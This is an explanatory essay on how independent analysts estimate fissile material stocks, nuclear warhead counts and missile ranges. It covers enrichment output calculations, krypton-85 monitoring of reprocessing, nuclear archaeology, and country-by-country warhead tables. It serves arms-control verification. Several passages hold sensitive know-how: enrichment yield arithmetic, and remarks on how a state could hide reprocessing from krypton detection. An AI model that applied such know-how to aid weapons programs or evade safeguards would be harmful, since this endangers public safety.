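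### Enriched uranium from plant capacity

An enrichment plant divides its feed into a product, which contains more uranium-235, and tails, which contain less. Let *m* stand for mass and *x* for the fraction of uranium-235, with subscripts *F* for feed, *P* for product and *W* for tails. Since uranium only moves from one stream to another, the amount of feed for each kilogram of product is

$$\frac{m_F}{m_P} = \frac{x_P - x_W}{x_F - x_W}$$

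The separative work *D* is the total "value" of the two outgoing streams minus the value of the feed:

$$D = m_P V(x_P) + m_W V(x_W) - m_F V(x_F), \qquad V(x) = (2x-1)\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

The value function *V* measures how thoroughly a plant has separated the two isotopes. It is zero for an even mixture and rises as the mixture approaches either pure isotope.

Suppose a plant makes 90 percent enriched uranium from natural uranium (0.711 percent) and leaves 0.3 percent in the tails. Each kilogram of product needs 218.2 kilograms of feed and leaves 217.2 kilograms of tails. The values are 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed, so the work is

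$$1.758 + 217.2 \times 5.771 - 218.2 \times 4.869 \approx 193 \text{ SWU per kilogram}$$

A plant with a capacity of 10,000 SWU a year could make about 52 kilograms, a little more than twice the 25 kilograms that the International Atomic Energy Agency regards as significant. The same plant could produce much more or somewhat less, depending on what the operators feed into it and how much uranium-235 they leave behind:

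| Feed | Uranium-235 left in tails | SWU per kg of product | Yearly output at 10,000 SWU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 0.3% | 193 | 52 kg |
| Natural uranium | 0.2% | 227 | 44 kg |
| Reactor fuel at 3.5% | 0.711% | 54 | 185 kg |

The last row is high because most of the enrichment work goes into getting from natural uranium to reactor fuel. A state with a stock of low-enriched uranium can therefore make weapon-grade material several times faster than one would estimate from the size of its plant alone.

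Outsiders rarely know an enrichment plant's capacity, so they multiply an estimated number of centrifuges by an assumed output for each. Olli Heinonen thought the halls at Kangson could hold 5,000 to 6,000 machines, a fairly narrow range. If 5,500 machines each delivered 4 separative work units (SWU) a year, they would yield about 114 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year from natural feed, but at 2 SWU each they would yield 57. An analyst can measure floor area from satellite images but can't see how fast the rotors spin or how many machines have broken.

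### The American uranium balance

For the United States, von Hippel and colleagues could use published figures for enrichment capacity. The government reported the separative work of its three enrichment plants for each year, along with the percentage of uranium-235 left in the tails. It had also said that the plants enriched all the uranium in US weapons between 1944 and 1964.

The plants had performed about 157 million SWU through 1964. If all of it had gone into making weapon-grade uranium from natural feed, output by July 1964 would have been 775 tonnes. That is about 200 SWU per kilogram, in line with the first two rows of the table. If production for weapons had stopped six months earlier, output would have been 740 tonnes. The authors didn't know which date was right, so they used 758 ± 18 tonnes.

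The assumption about natural feed also needed correcting. In the mid-1950s the plants were using natural uranium about as fast as the government could buy it, and the uranium-235 in the tails fell to a record low of 0.163 percent. Cochran and colleagues inferred that the operators had run short and were feeding old tails back through the plants, which takes more work for each kilogram of product. If they did so throughout 1956 and 1957, it reduced output by 26 tonnes. Von Hippel and colleagues took the midpoint between zero and 26, subtracted 13 ± 13 tonnes, and arrived at 745 ± 22 tonnes.

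They then had to find everything else that had used enrichment work or weapon-grade uranium. Grouped by purpose, their balance looks like this:

| Item | Tonnes of weapon-grade uranium |
|---|---|
| Equivalent of all enrichment work to 1964 | 745 ± 22 |
| Low-enriched fuel for plutonium production reactors | −11 |
| Low-enriched fuel for civilian power reactors | −12 |
| Highly enriched fuel for the Savannah River reactors | −41 |
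| Naval reactor fuel, through 1964 | −11 |
| Research, space and other reactors | −25 |
| Exports to Britain and France for military use | −6 |
| Weapons tests | −20 |
| **Left after these deductions** | **619 ± 31** |
| Processing losses and unidentified non-weapons stock | about −70 |
| **In weapons or available for them** | **550 ± 60** |

Estimating the uranium used in naval reactors took a lot of work for a small deduction. The Navy didn't publish the uranium content of its reactor cores, but Admiral Hyman Rickover, who had run its reactor program, had told Congress on three occasions how many cores it had bought and how many reactors were operating. The numbers implied that the Navy kept about one and a quarter extra cores for every reactor in service. The record of another hearing, in 1959, included the specifications of a submarine core that the United States was considering offering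 to France, which contained 40 kilograms of uranium-235. From that core's rated power, the authors calculated about 3 grams of uranium-235 per shaft horsepower. They then worked out how many cores each nuclear ship listed in *Jane's Fighting Ships*, a naval reference book, would have needed by 1965. The result was 10 tonnes of uranium-235, or 11 tonnes of weapon-grade equivalent. They thought this could be wrong by half, which would change the final figure by 1 percent.

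Savannah River mattered more. From 1968 its reactors ran on highly enriched fuel, and their recorded heat output implied that they had used up about 33 tonnes of uranium-235 by 1984. An estimated 19 tonnes more were tied up in the fuel cycle. Reprocessing plants had recovered about 28 tonnes from used naval, research and other fuel, so the remaining 24 tonnes, equivalent to 26 tonnes of weapon-grade uranium, must have come from the old weapons stock. The rest of the 41 tonnes covers possible tritium production before 1965 and expected needs up to 1989.

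The analysts had almost no data on how much uranium weapons tests had consumed. The United States had carried out more than 700 tests, about 3 percent of the number of warheads then in the stockpile, so they assumed that testing had consumed 3 percent of the uranium.

The largest uncertainty is in the second-to-last line, where the authors allowed 50 ± 50 tonnes for stocks of highly enriched uranium that might exist outside the weapons program without their knowledge. This was a guess, and it roughly doubled the final error. Their text uses 2 percent for processing losses and their table uses 3 percent, but the answer rounds to 550 tonnes either way. Cochran and colleagues made a similar estimate and preferred 500 tonnes, at the low end of the range.

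As a check, von Hippel and colleagues compared the uranium-235 the government had bought with the amount they could account for. The government had bought about 250,000 tonnes of natural uranium, which contained 1,780 tonnes of uranium-235. The amounts in weapons, fuel, stockpiles, waste and tails added up to 1,823 ± 53 tonnes. The agreement makes it unlikely that they had overlooked a very large use. It is a weaker check on the weapons stock itself, since moving 50 tonnes from weapons to another category of highly enriched uranium would leave the total unchanged. The totals the US government later declared for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are a much better test.

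### Soviet plutonium from krypton in the air

The same authors estimated Soviet plutonium production from krypton-85, a gas that escapes when a plant reprocesses fuel. It forms in about 0.3 percent of uranium-235 fissions, hardly reacts with anything and doesn't wash out in rain. Its half-life of nearly 11 years is long enough for it to spread around the world.

The analysts first had to estimate how much krypton-85 the atmosphere contained. Most of the accurate readings came from Europe, within a few hundred kilometers of French and British reprocessing plants, where a passing plume could more than double the concentration. Readings from voyages up and down the Atlantic were more useful, and showed the sea-level average rising by about half a picocurie (a trillionth of a curie) per cubic meter each year. Air crosses the equator slowly, so concentrations in the southern hemisphere were 12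 to 18 percent lower in the early 1980s. For the stratosphere, the analysts had only one set of measurements, from 1973, and assumed that the proportions had stayed the same. They then converted the average concentration over the whole atmosphere into a quantity of gas, at about 4 million curies for every picocurie per cubic meter. Finally, they added the krypton-85 that had already decayed to get the total that humans had ever released.

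The authors then subtracted the krypton released by other sources. They calculated releases from US military reprocessing, mostly using reactor heat, and from Britain's power reactors. They added smaller amounts from plants elsewhere in Europe and in Japan, from weapons tests and from leaking fuel. France reported krypton releases from its plant at La Hague that were about 50 percent higher than the fuel it reported reprocessing there could explain, and the French government didn't answer repeated requests for clarification. The discrepancy was small, though, at less than a million curies.

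| Date | Total ever released | Weapons tests and non-communist countries | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1964 | 42 ± 5 | 29 ± 3 | 12 ± 6 |
| Mid-1972 | 75 ± 7 | 53 | 23 ± 9 |
| Start of 1981 | 126 ± 5 | 75 ± 7 | 51 ± 8 |
| Start of 1984 | 145 ± 5 | 86 | 59 ± 10 |

*Millions of curies of krypton-85, rounded, from von Hippel and colleagues.*

The authors rounded the last remainder to 60 ± 10 million curies and assigned it to the Soviet Union. To convert it, they used the same fission figures as for reactor heat. The fissions that accompany one gram of weapon-grade plutonium produce about 0.46 curies of krypton-85, and a year's decay before reprocessing reduces that to 0.43. The report's text gives the factor as 0.43 *million* curies per gram, an evident slip for "per tonne". With the right unit, the estimate is

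$$\frac{60 \text{ million curies}}{0.43 \text{ million curies per tonne}} \approx 140 \text{ tonnes}$$

with an error of 25 tonnes. A mistake of only 10 percent in the non-Soviet releases would shift the result by 20 tonnes, most of the stated error.

This is an upper estimate because it treats all the remaining krypton as a by-product of plutonium production for weapons. Soviet plants must also have reprocessed fuel from submarines, research reactors and tritium production. The remainder also covers every communist country, so it would include any Chinese releases.

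To see how large the exaggeration might be, they applied the method to the United States. US krypton releases implied 110 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium, against 90 ± 7 tonnes from better records, so the method overshot by about a fifth. If Soviet plants had handled the same mix of fuel, the Soviet estimate would fall from 140 tonnes to about 115, but no outsider knew the Soviet mix. They had also calculated much of the US krypton from reactor heat, so the test checked the conversion from krypton to plutonium but did little to check the air measurements or the subtraction.

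The upper limit of 140 tonnes depends on the assumption that the Soviet Union, like the United States, captured a negligible amount of krypton-85. The Soviet Union did capture some, which it sold for about $300 a curie. If its plants had captured a large share, the true figure could have been higher than 140 tonnes.

The trend in the table was perhaps more informative than the total. Between 1972 and 1984 the remainder grew by about 3.2 million curies a year, the equivalent of 7.4 ± 2.8 tonnes of plutonium a year. The United States had made about that much each year at its peak in the early 1960s, before President Johnson cut production, a cut the Soviet Union had apparently not matched. Uranium enrichment left no comparable record in the atmosphere because it involves no fission and so releases no krypton.

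### Why the gas reveals less now

Governments used krypton long before academics did. *Remote detection of undeclared reprocessing* (Schoeppner, 2018) describes how British Canberra bombers filled bottles with air over Soviet territory in the 1950s, usually at altitudes above 6 kilometers. Air at that height has mixed for about a week, so a single nearby plume doesn't dominate the sample. The flights had a great advantage because people had been releasing the gas only since 1944, so there was still little of it in the air.

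The background is now higher after seven decades of reprocessing, and the large plants still operating add irregular pulses to it. In 1986 the aim was to measure the Soviet Union's entire plutonium output, whose production had released some 60 million curies. Inspectors now want to detect a state separating 8 kilograms of plutonium, the amount the International Atomic Energy Agency treats as significant. Schoeppner assumes that this would release at least 128 trillion becquerels (radioactive decays per second), or about 3,500 curies. That is almost exactly what the 1986 conversion factor gives, and about 1/17,000 of the Soviet total.

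He estimates that about 50 air samples a day, taken at random locations, could detect significant secret reprocessing with 90 percent certainty in an area of 10 million square kilometers, roughly the size of China or the United States. For a small plant that separates only one or two bombs' worth over a year, the probability drops to about 50 percent, and restoring it to 90 percent would take about 150 samples. Excluding regions without roads or power lines would reduce the number of samples needed.

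The gas is still useful at a known site. In case studies of Yongbyon and of Dimona, Israel's reprocessing site, Schoeppner found that two or three monitoring stations downwind would be enough to verify that a plant had shut down. The stations wouldn't reliably measure how much plutonium a working plant was separating, because shifting winds and uneven releases change the readings too much. Even a perfect measurement of the gas would leave the plutonium estimate uncertain by a factor of about two, because the ratio of gas to plutonium depends on the fuel. Fuel from a heavy-water reactor run for weapon-grade plutonium contains about 17 trillion becquerels of the gas per kilogram of plutonium when it leaves the reactor, whereas ordinary power-reactor fuel contains at least 32 trillion.

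A state could also try to trap the krypton. Trials of cryogenic distillation have captured 99 percent or more of it, but the process can accumulate explosive ozone, and no plant is known to use it routinely. A secret plant using it would be running a prototype, and an accident could release all the stored gas. It would be simpler to let the spent fuel sit for 22 years before reprocessing, by which time it loses three quarters of its krypton-85, but few weapons programs would wait that long.

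Schoeppner argues that if countries stopped civilian reprocessing, the same decay could restore the method. The background would level off and then fall over the following decades, and analysts could learn more from each air sample. France, Russia, India and Japan all had civilian programs when he wrote, so the proposal had powerful opponents.

### Nuclear archaeology

Nuclear archaeology is the attempt to reconstruct a closed reactor's history from the materials around its fuel. Many plutonium production reactors, including Yongbyon's, contain blocks of graphite that slow the neutrons down. Even very pure graphite has traces of other elements, and over the years neutrons change the proportions of those elements' isotopes.

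Boron is the simplest example. Boron-10 absorbs neutrons readily and boron-11 almost never does, so the ratio *R* of the two falls from its natural value *R*₀ as exposure builds up. If σ is the absorption cross-section, which expresses how likely a boron-10 atom is to capture a neutron, the total number of neutrons that have passed through each square centimeter is

$$\Phi = \frac{1}{\sigma}\ln\frac{R_0}{R}$$

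For slow neutrons, σ is about 3.8 × 10⁻²¹ square centimeters, so a sample in which the ratio has halved has been exposed to about 1.8 × 10²⁰ neutrons per square centimeter. Boron-10 burns away too quickly to record decades of operation, so for long exposures analysts would use an element that changes more slowly, such as titanium. With samples from enough places, they can map the exposure across the core, then use a computer model of the reactor to estimate total plutonium production.

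Sampling the graphite avoids the weakest part of the Yongbyon calculation, because the graphite holds a cumulative record of the reactor's power and operating time. But it requires access that outsiders can't get by buying images. Someone has to enter the reactor, drill samples from known positions and take them to a laboratory. The analysts also need design drawings and an honest account of any graphite that the operators replaced. Even then, the samples can't distinguish neutrons that made plutonium from neutrons that made tritium. Outside scientists can develop and publish the method, but only the owner, or an inspector with the owner's consent, can apply it.

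For uranium, the record is the heap of tails. If all the feed was natural uranium, the mass of product follows from the mass of tails:

$$m_P = m_W\,\frac{x_F - x_W}{x_P - x_F}$$

A plant that left 100,000 tonnes of tails at 0.3 percent could have made about 460 tonnes of uranium enriched to 90 percent or about 14,700 tonnes of reactor fuel at 3.5 percent. The tails would have the same weight and uranium-235 content either way, so inspectors would need the plant's records or further isotopic evidence to tell which it made. Operators who run old tails through the plant again, as the Americans probably did in the 1950s, also destroy some of the evidence.

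### Current estimates

The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts that von Hippel co-chaired until 2014, now compiles the most widely used totals. IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) estimates that at the start of 2025 the world had about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, not counting material already used in reactors, and about 570 tonnes of separated plutonium. According to IPFM's *Fissile material stocks*, about 1,100 tonnes of the uranium and only about 140 tonnes of the plutonium are in weapons or available for them. By weight, nearly nine tenths of this military material is uranium, which outsiders find much harder to trace than plutonium.

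SIPRI, the Stockholm institute that publishes these figures in its yearbook, also uses fissile material production as one basis for its estimates of warhead numbers. It warns that nuclear-armed states are generally becoming less open about their arsenals.

The reliability of a national figure depends on who supplied it. Japan is among the countries that declare their civilian plutonium every year. IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026) reports that Japan owned 44.4 tonnes at the end of 2024, of which 8.6 tonnes were in Japan. International inspectors monitor Japan's reprocessing plants, but a declaration can be precise to a tenth of a tonne without being verified. Of the about 379 tonnes of civilian plutonium that countries declared in all, only about 146 tonnes were under safeguards.

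North Korea makes no such declaration and admits no inspectors. If the Yongbyon reactor ran for between 150 and 330 days a year, ten years of operation would have produced 27 to 59 kilograms of plutonium, including any in fuel that has not yet been reprocessed. The range for uranium is wider. One hall of 5,500 centrifuges produces 57 to 114 kilograms a year under the assumptions used above for Kangson, and the total depends on how many such halls exist, when each one started and what the operators fed into them.

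## Counting nuclear warheads

Fissile material limits how many warheads a country can build, but the best-known counts start from the missiles, submarines and aircraft that would carry them. These counts appear in the Nuclear Notebook, a column published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists since 1987 and now written by Hans Kristensen, Matt Korda, Eliana Johns and Mackenzie Knight-Boyle of the Federation of American Scientists. Kristensen and Korda also compile the warhead tables in SIPRI's yearbook, and the Congressional Research Service cites the federation's figures in its briefings, so the same number in all three places is a single estimate rather than three independent ones.

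### From launchers to a total

For each type of weapon, the authors count the launchers and multiply by the number of warheads they think each one carries. They then add the reserve of strategic (long-range) warheads and the non-strategic (shorter-range) weapons. If *n* is the number of launchers of type *i*, *w* the warheads on each, *R* the strategic reserve and *T* the non-strategic weapons, the stockpile is

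$$S = \sum_i n_i w_i + R + T$$

Retired warheads appear on a separate line. The estimates draw on public sources and, where possible, on private conversations with officials that readers can't check.

*United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts the US stockpile at about 3,700 warheads. The table combines its figures for deployed warheads with the totals for each force from the yearbook chapter *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026). Subtracting the deployed warheads from the totals gives the number in storage.

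| US force | Deployed | In storage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based long-range missiles | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| Submarine missiles | 970 | 925 | 1,895 |
| Bombers | 300 | 505 | 805 |
| Non-strategic bombs | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| **Stockpile** | **1,770** | **1,930** | **3,700** |
| Retired, awaiting dismantlement | | | 1,342 |
| **Total inventory** | | | **5,042** |

The evidence is best for the land-based missiles. The Air Force keeps 400 Minuteman III missiles in 450 silos, with one warhead on each missile. Half the missiles carry a type of warhead that would fit three to a missile, so the estimate for the force is 200 × 3 + 200 × 1 = 800 warheads, with 400 counted as spares.

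The 14 missile submarines have 20 usable tubes each, or 280 in all, but some boats are always in port for repairs. Analysts used data that the United States published under New START to find how many missiles and warheads are on board. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* reproduces a breakdown from September 2022, which lists 220 submarine missiles with 981 warheads, or about 4.5 per missile. The estimate of 970 warheads is close to that total.

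Treaty data are little help with bombers because the treaty counts each bomber as one warhead. Photographs show which B-52s can carry nuclear weapons, because small fins on the sides distinguish nuclear-capable aircraft from conventional ones. But they don't show how many weapons are in the bunkers at bomber bases, so the figure of 300 depends more on the authors' judgment, as does the figure for non-strategic bombs. The authors place about 100 of these bombs at six bases in five European countries, and think the number has fallen since 2009 partly because two of the bases lost storage capacity.

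A short calculation reconciles the treaty's total with the Notebook's. In September 2022 the treaty total was 1,420 warheads, including 43 counted for bombers. Removing those 43 and adding the 300 bomber weapons and the 100 bombs in Europe gives 1,777, almost exactly the Notebook's 1,770. The totals differ in how they count bomber weapons and in whether they include the bombs in Europe, but their missile warhead counts are nearly the same.

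The sum of exactly 3,700 is less impressive than it looks. The Notebook's text allows for up to 1,920 submarine warheads, which would bring the total to 3,725. The approximate total was already known, because the government had said that it held 3,748 warheads in September 2023, and the Notebook subtracted an allowance for later retirements. So for the United States, the launcher count mainly shows how a nearly known total is divided among the forces. The estimate of retired warheads also depends on official data, in this case the number the government dismantles each year. It dismantled only 69 in 2023, compared with more than 1,000 a year in the 1990s.

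### Official totals come and go

The US government has started and stopped publishing its stockpile size several times. It first released a current total in 2010, which was within 13 warheads of the Notebook's estimate. In March 2018 it reported 3,822 warheads as of September 2017, but the Trump administration ended the practice the following year. The Biden administration resumed it in 2021, reporting 3,750 warheads as of September 2020. It then refused requests for newer data until 2024, when it responded to a request from the federation by releasing a total of 3,748 as of September 2023.

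The Notebook's last estimate before that release was 3,708 warheads, which was 40 too low. The stockpile had shrunk by 24 warheads a year between 2017 and 2020, and at that rate it would have reached 3,678 by 2023. Instead, it fell by only two in total over those three years. The 1 percent error was small, but it built up in three years, in the most open of the nuclear-armed states, because the expected retirements hadn't happened.

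Other governments have become more secretive too. Britain said in 2021 that it would stop publishing its stockpile and deployment figures, and France announced a similar decision in early 2026, according to Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, which the authors have since updated. Their estimates for the beginning of 2026 therefore rest on very different evidence:

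| Country | Stockpile | Retired | Main public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,020 | Treaty data until 2023, US statements, images |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,342 | Official total for September 2023 |
| China | 620 | – | Launchers, images, Pentagon totals |
| France | 290 | up to 80 | Official figures until 2026 |
| Britain | 225 | – | Official figures until 2021 |
| India | 190 | – | Launchers and fissile material |
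| Pakistan | 170 | – | Launchers and fissile material |
| Israel | 90 | – | Fissile material, launchers, US intelligence estimates |
| North Korea | 60 | – | Fissile material |

The warhead estimates come with written descriptions of confidence but no error ranges. Confidence is highest for the United States, Russia, Britain and France, lower for China, and lowest for India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

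### A ceiling from fissile material

For a country that publishes almost nothing, an analyst can divide its estimated fissile material by the amount in one warhead. With *M* for the stock of a material and *m* for the amount each weapon needs, the largest number of weapons is

$$N_{\max} = \frac{M_{\text{Pu}}}{m_{\text{Pu}}} + \frac{M_{\text{HEU}}}{m_{\text{HEU}}}$$

if each weapon uses either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Many thermonuclear warheads use both, with a plutonium first stage that sets off a second stage containing uranium. In that case the scarcer material sets the limit, and the ceiling is the smaller of the two fractions.

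Governments keep secret how much plutonium or uranium their warheads contain. Analysts can start from the International Atomic Energy Agency's thresholds of 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235, but the agency chose these to guide inspections, and they include an allowance for material lost in manufacture. An experienced weapons designer can build a warhead with less.

North Korea shows how much depends on this choice. Suppose the Yongbyon reactor and one hall of 5,500 centrifuges each ran for ten years at the rates worked out earlier. They would have made 27 to 59 kilograms of plutonium and 570 to 1,140 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium. If each weapon uses one material or the other, the ceiling is:

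| Assumed amount per weapon | Low production | High production |
|---|---|---|
| 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium | 26 | 53 |
| 4 kg of plutonium or 12.5 kg of uranium | 52 | 106 |

The country's six nuclear tests would reduce each figure by about six. Uranium supplies more than four fifths of the weapons in every case, so the result depends mostly on the material that outsiders find harder to trace. Halving the amount assumed per weapon doubles the ceiling, and satellite images can't show which amount is right. Kristensen and colleagues think North Korea may have enough material for at least 90 warheads and has assembled about 60. Both numbers fall within the table's range, which is wide enough to include many others.

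Analysts who have estimates of both a country's warheads and its material can calculate how much material is available per warhead. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) cite an assessment that China has about 2.9 tonnes of plutonium and 14 tonnes of highly enriched uranium for weapons. At 8 kilograms per warhead, the plutonium is enough for about 360 warheads, far fewer than the 620 they think China has. Unless one of the estimates is badly wrong, Chinese warheads must contain less than 8 kilograms on average. If all 620 use plutonium, the average is at most 4.7 kilograms. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues also think the stock could support about 1,000 warheads, with an average of 2.9 kilograms of plutonium and 14 kilograms of uranium in each.

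The result is a true ceiling only if the analyst hasn't underestimated the material, for example by missing a hidden enrichment plant, or overestimated the amount per weapon. Even then, the ceiling can be far above the real number, because a country may keep material in storage or lack missiles to carry more warheads. Israel has produced enough plutonium for 100 to 200 warheads, but Kristensen and colleagues estimate that it has about 90, based on the number of its missiles and aircraft and on US intelligence estimates.

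Analysts stress that neither the Indian and Pakistani governments nor Western ones publish useful figures on the two countries' warheads. Counting launchers can narrow the range of estimates, but many nuclear-capable missiles and aircraft can also carry conventional weapons, so analysts still have to judge how many have a nuclear role.

### China's silos

Counting launchers works poorly when a country builds the launchers, missiles and warheads at different speeds. China has built about 320 silos for solid-fuel missiles in the three desert fields that analysts discovered in 2021. Nobody outside the governments concerned knows how many contain missiles or how many warheads China has made for them. Kristensen and colleagues' table *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) reaches 620 as follows:

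| Chinese force | Launchers | Warheads counted | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| DF-26 regional missiles | 300 | 100 | A third have a nuclear role |
| DF-5 missiles in older-type silos | 23 | 71 | One warhead each, or five on one version |
| DF-31A and AG road-mobile missiles | 104 | 104 | One each |
| DF-41 road-mobile missiles | 28 | 84 | Three each |
| DF-31B missiles in the new silos | 320 | 150 | China has made about half of the warheads |
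| Submarine missiles | 72 | 72 | One each |
| Bombers | 20 | 20 | One per aircraft on average |
| Made for weapons not yet in service | | 19 | |
| **Total** | | **620** | |

Some of these assumptions are based on visible evidence. For example, the number of garages at missile bases suggests 28 DF-41 launchers. Satellite images also showed that the newest submarines have 12 tubes each, after some observers had guessed 16. The assumption that a third of the DF-26 launchers have a nuclear role has much less support. If half of them did, the total would rise by 50. If each DF-41 carried only one warhead to increase its range, the total would fall by 56.

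The new silos affect the total more. Without them, and without the 19 warheads for future weapons, the force accounts for 451 warheads. One warhead in each of 100 silos would bring the total to 551, one in each of the 320 silos would bring it to 771, and three in each of the 320 would bring it to 1,411. The estimate assumes one per missile, on the view that China probably does not have a warhead small enough to fit several on a DF-31. In 2023, however, the general in charge of US nuclear forces told Congress that the DF-31A could carry more than one.

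The US Defense Department said in December 2025 that China's stockpile had remained in the "low 600s" through 2024. The department rarely publishes the evidence for such figures, because doing so could expose its intelligence sources. Kristensen and colleagues say they can't reproduce its total from the forces they observe unless they assign up to 160 warheads to the new silos, and they assign 150 in their own table. They acknowledge that they included these warheads partly to account for the department's figure, so the agreement between the two totals is little evidence that either is correct. They also warn that governments and private analysts can build on each other's estimates without readers noticing.

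Estimates of how many Chinese silos contain missiles have changed quickly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Chinese Nuclear Weapons, 2025* (2025) estimated that China had loaded about 30. In December 2025, the Pentagon's report said China had "likely" loaded more than 100. The Federation's analysts then examined images from several commercial companies and found no widespread loading at any of the three silo fields. Images from April and May 2024 showed covers over more than 30 silos at Yumen, but the covers were too low for loading a missile. The analysts think crews were repairing faulty silo lids.

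They don't claim the Pentagon is wrong, since commercial satellites can miss short events. A missile in a silo may also have no warhead, because China keeps nearly all its warheads in storage. They think China might have about 34 warheads on missiles, a figure based partly on what US officials told them privately. Analysts would learn more from images of missiles going into silos, or from signs of warhead storage nearby. Yumen and Hami have tunnels that could store warheads, but no one has shown what is in them.

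The Pentagon also expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. According to Kristensen and colleagues, it seems to have reached that number by extending the growth rate of 2019 to 2023. The same rate gives 1,500 by 2035, a projection the Pentagon published in 2022 and has since dropped. To grow from 620 warheads in January 2026 to 1,000 by January 2030, China would have to add 95 a year. The yearbook estimate rose by only 20 during 2025. Growth may speed up when more missiles are ready, and new reactors could eventually supply the plutonium. By some estimates, two breeder reactors that China says are for civilian use could make 330 kilograms a year. At 2.9 to 4.7 kilograms per warhead, that is enough for 70 to 114 warheads a year.

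Critics disagree about whether such forecasts are usually too high or too low. *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Mark Schneider, 2026) argues that the Pentagon has a poor record of tracking the growth of China's arsenal. It quotes the then commander of US nuclear forces, who said in 2025 that China had outpaced every earlier estimate. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation thinks China's silo construction has pushed analysts' projections toward the high end.

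The record supports each side for a different period. In 1984 US military intelligence projected that China would have more than 800 warheads by 1994, and in 1999 it projected more than 460 by 2020. The Pentagon's estimate for 2020 was in the low 200s, but it then tripled in about four years. Pentagon forecasters had overestimated the program while it was growing slowly and were then surprised by how fast it grew, so their past errors are little help in judging whether the current forecast is too high or too low.

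### Russia and the end of treaty data

In *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026), Kristensen and Korda estimate that Russia has a stockpile of about 4,400 warheads. Of these, 1,596 are on missiles and 200 are at bomber bases, while another 810 strategic warheads and 1,794 non-strategic ones are in storage.

Schneider has also criticized the Notebook's estimates for Russia. He argues that the Notebook assumes Russia kept to the treaty's limits and overlooks Russian statements pointing to larger forces. If he is right, its figure for deployed warheads is too low. Its total would also be too low if Russia has built more warheads than the Notebook estimates, but not if Russia has only moved spare warheads from storage to missiles.

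The paper's description of its method answers part of this. According to the paper, the estimate of about 892 warheads on Russia's land-based long-range missiles is based on satellite images, treaty data and statements by senior Russian generals. It therefore does use Russian statements, though it may give them less weight than Schneider would. The treaty data did not depend only on Russia's word either. The United States and Russia carried out a total of 328 on-site inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about their forces.

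The current estimate isn't simply the treaty limit, either. New START allowed 1,550 deployed warheads, including one for each bomber, and the estimate is now 1,596 on missiles alone. But Schneider's suspicion has some basis in earlier figures. The 2025 estimate was 1,718 deployed warheads. If about 200 were at bomber bases, as in 2026, the missiles carried about 1,518, just below the limit.

An official US figure supports the yearbook's total for Russian strategic warheads. In March 2026 the commander of US nuclear forces told Congress that Russia had about 4,600 warheads, 2,600 of them strategic. The yearbook's three strategic figures add up to 2,606. The two sources differ almost entirely on non-strategic warheads, where the commander's numbers imply about 2,000 and the yearbook lists 1,794. Schneider's objection about treaty limits doesn't apply to these weapons, because New START didn't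 cover them. In 2020 US officials predicted large growth in their number, but the State Department said in March 2026 that it saw no sign of a large-scale increase.

Only direct evidence could settle how many warheads Russian missiles carry. Under New START, inspectors could choose a missile and count the objects on its front end. Satellite images can't show how many warheads are loaded, and a test flight shows only how many a missile can carry. A Russian statement would help if it gave the number loaded on a particular unit's missiles, rather than the number they can carry. It would help more if an intercepted document or a US intelligence release confirmed it.

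That kind of evidence has become much scarcer. Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, and the United States published its last treaty total that May, counting 1,419 warheads on 662 missiles and bombers at the start of March. The treaty expired in February 2026. Russian officials said they would stay within its limits as long as the United States did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*, but that promise provides no data. Korda told Fox News that countries now have to rely on "national technical means", which are their own satellites and other intelligence systems that outside analysts don't have.

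Estimates of deployed warheads lose the most reliability. The United States could put three warheads instead of one on 200 of its Minuteman missiles, which would raise the deployed total from 1,770 to 2,170 without changing the stockpile of 3,700. The Navy might also reopen the four missile tubes it closed on each submarine to meet the treaty's limits. Russia could draw on its 810 stored strategic warheads. Analysts might notice the extra traffic at missile bases, but it could look much like maintenance, and they would have no new declaration to compare it with.

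Year-to-year changes are also harder to interpret. The estimate of Russia's stockpile rose from 4,309 to 4,400 between January 2025 and January 2026. Kristensen and Korda attribute most of the increase to their own reassessment of Russia's non-strategic forces, so the rise doesn't mean Russia built 91 warheads in a year.

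## Calculating missile range and explosive yield

Outside analysts use tests to estimate how far missiles can fly and how powerful their warheads are, which a count of launchers doesn't show. They estimate range from the peak height, distance and duration of a test flight, and yield (the energy of an explosion) from the waves sent out by an underground test, which seismometers can record thousands of kilometers away. The physics that links these measurements to range and yield is the same in every country, whereas nobody has found a comparable law for what an AI model can do. But the range estimate also depends on the weight of the missile's payload, and the yield estimate on the rock around the bomb, and outsiders rarely observe either.

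### The rocket equation

A rocket gains speed by throwing exhaust out behind it. If *v*ₑ is the speed of the exhaust, *m*₀ the rocket's mass at ignition and *m*₁ its mass when the fuel runs out, the gain in speed is

$$\Delta v = v_e \ln\frac{m_0}{m_1}$$

The payload is part of both masses, but it matters far more in *m*₁, because the propellant is gone by then. *GUI Missile Flyout* (Forden, 2007), for example, presents a free simulation program that includes parameters for the Soviet-designed Scud-B. With a payload of one tonne, the missile weighs 5,897 kilograms at launch and 2,198 at burnout, and its exhaust leaves at about 2.26 kilometers per second. The equation gives a gain in speed of 2.2 kilometers per second, compared with 3.2 without the payload.

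These figures ignore gravity and air resistance, which slow a real missile while it climbs. The program calculates a range of 288 kilometers for the Scud-B. In a vacuum, an object would need a speed of only about 1.7 kilometers per second to go that far, so gravity and air resistance reduce the missile's speed by roughly half a kilometer per second.

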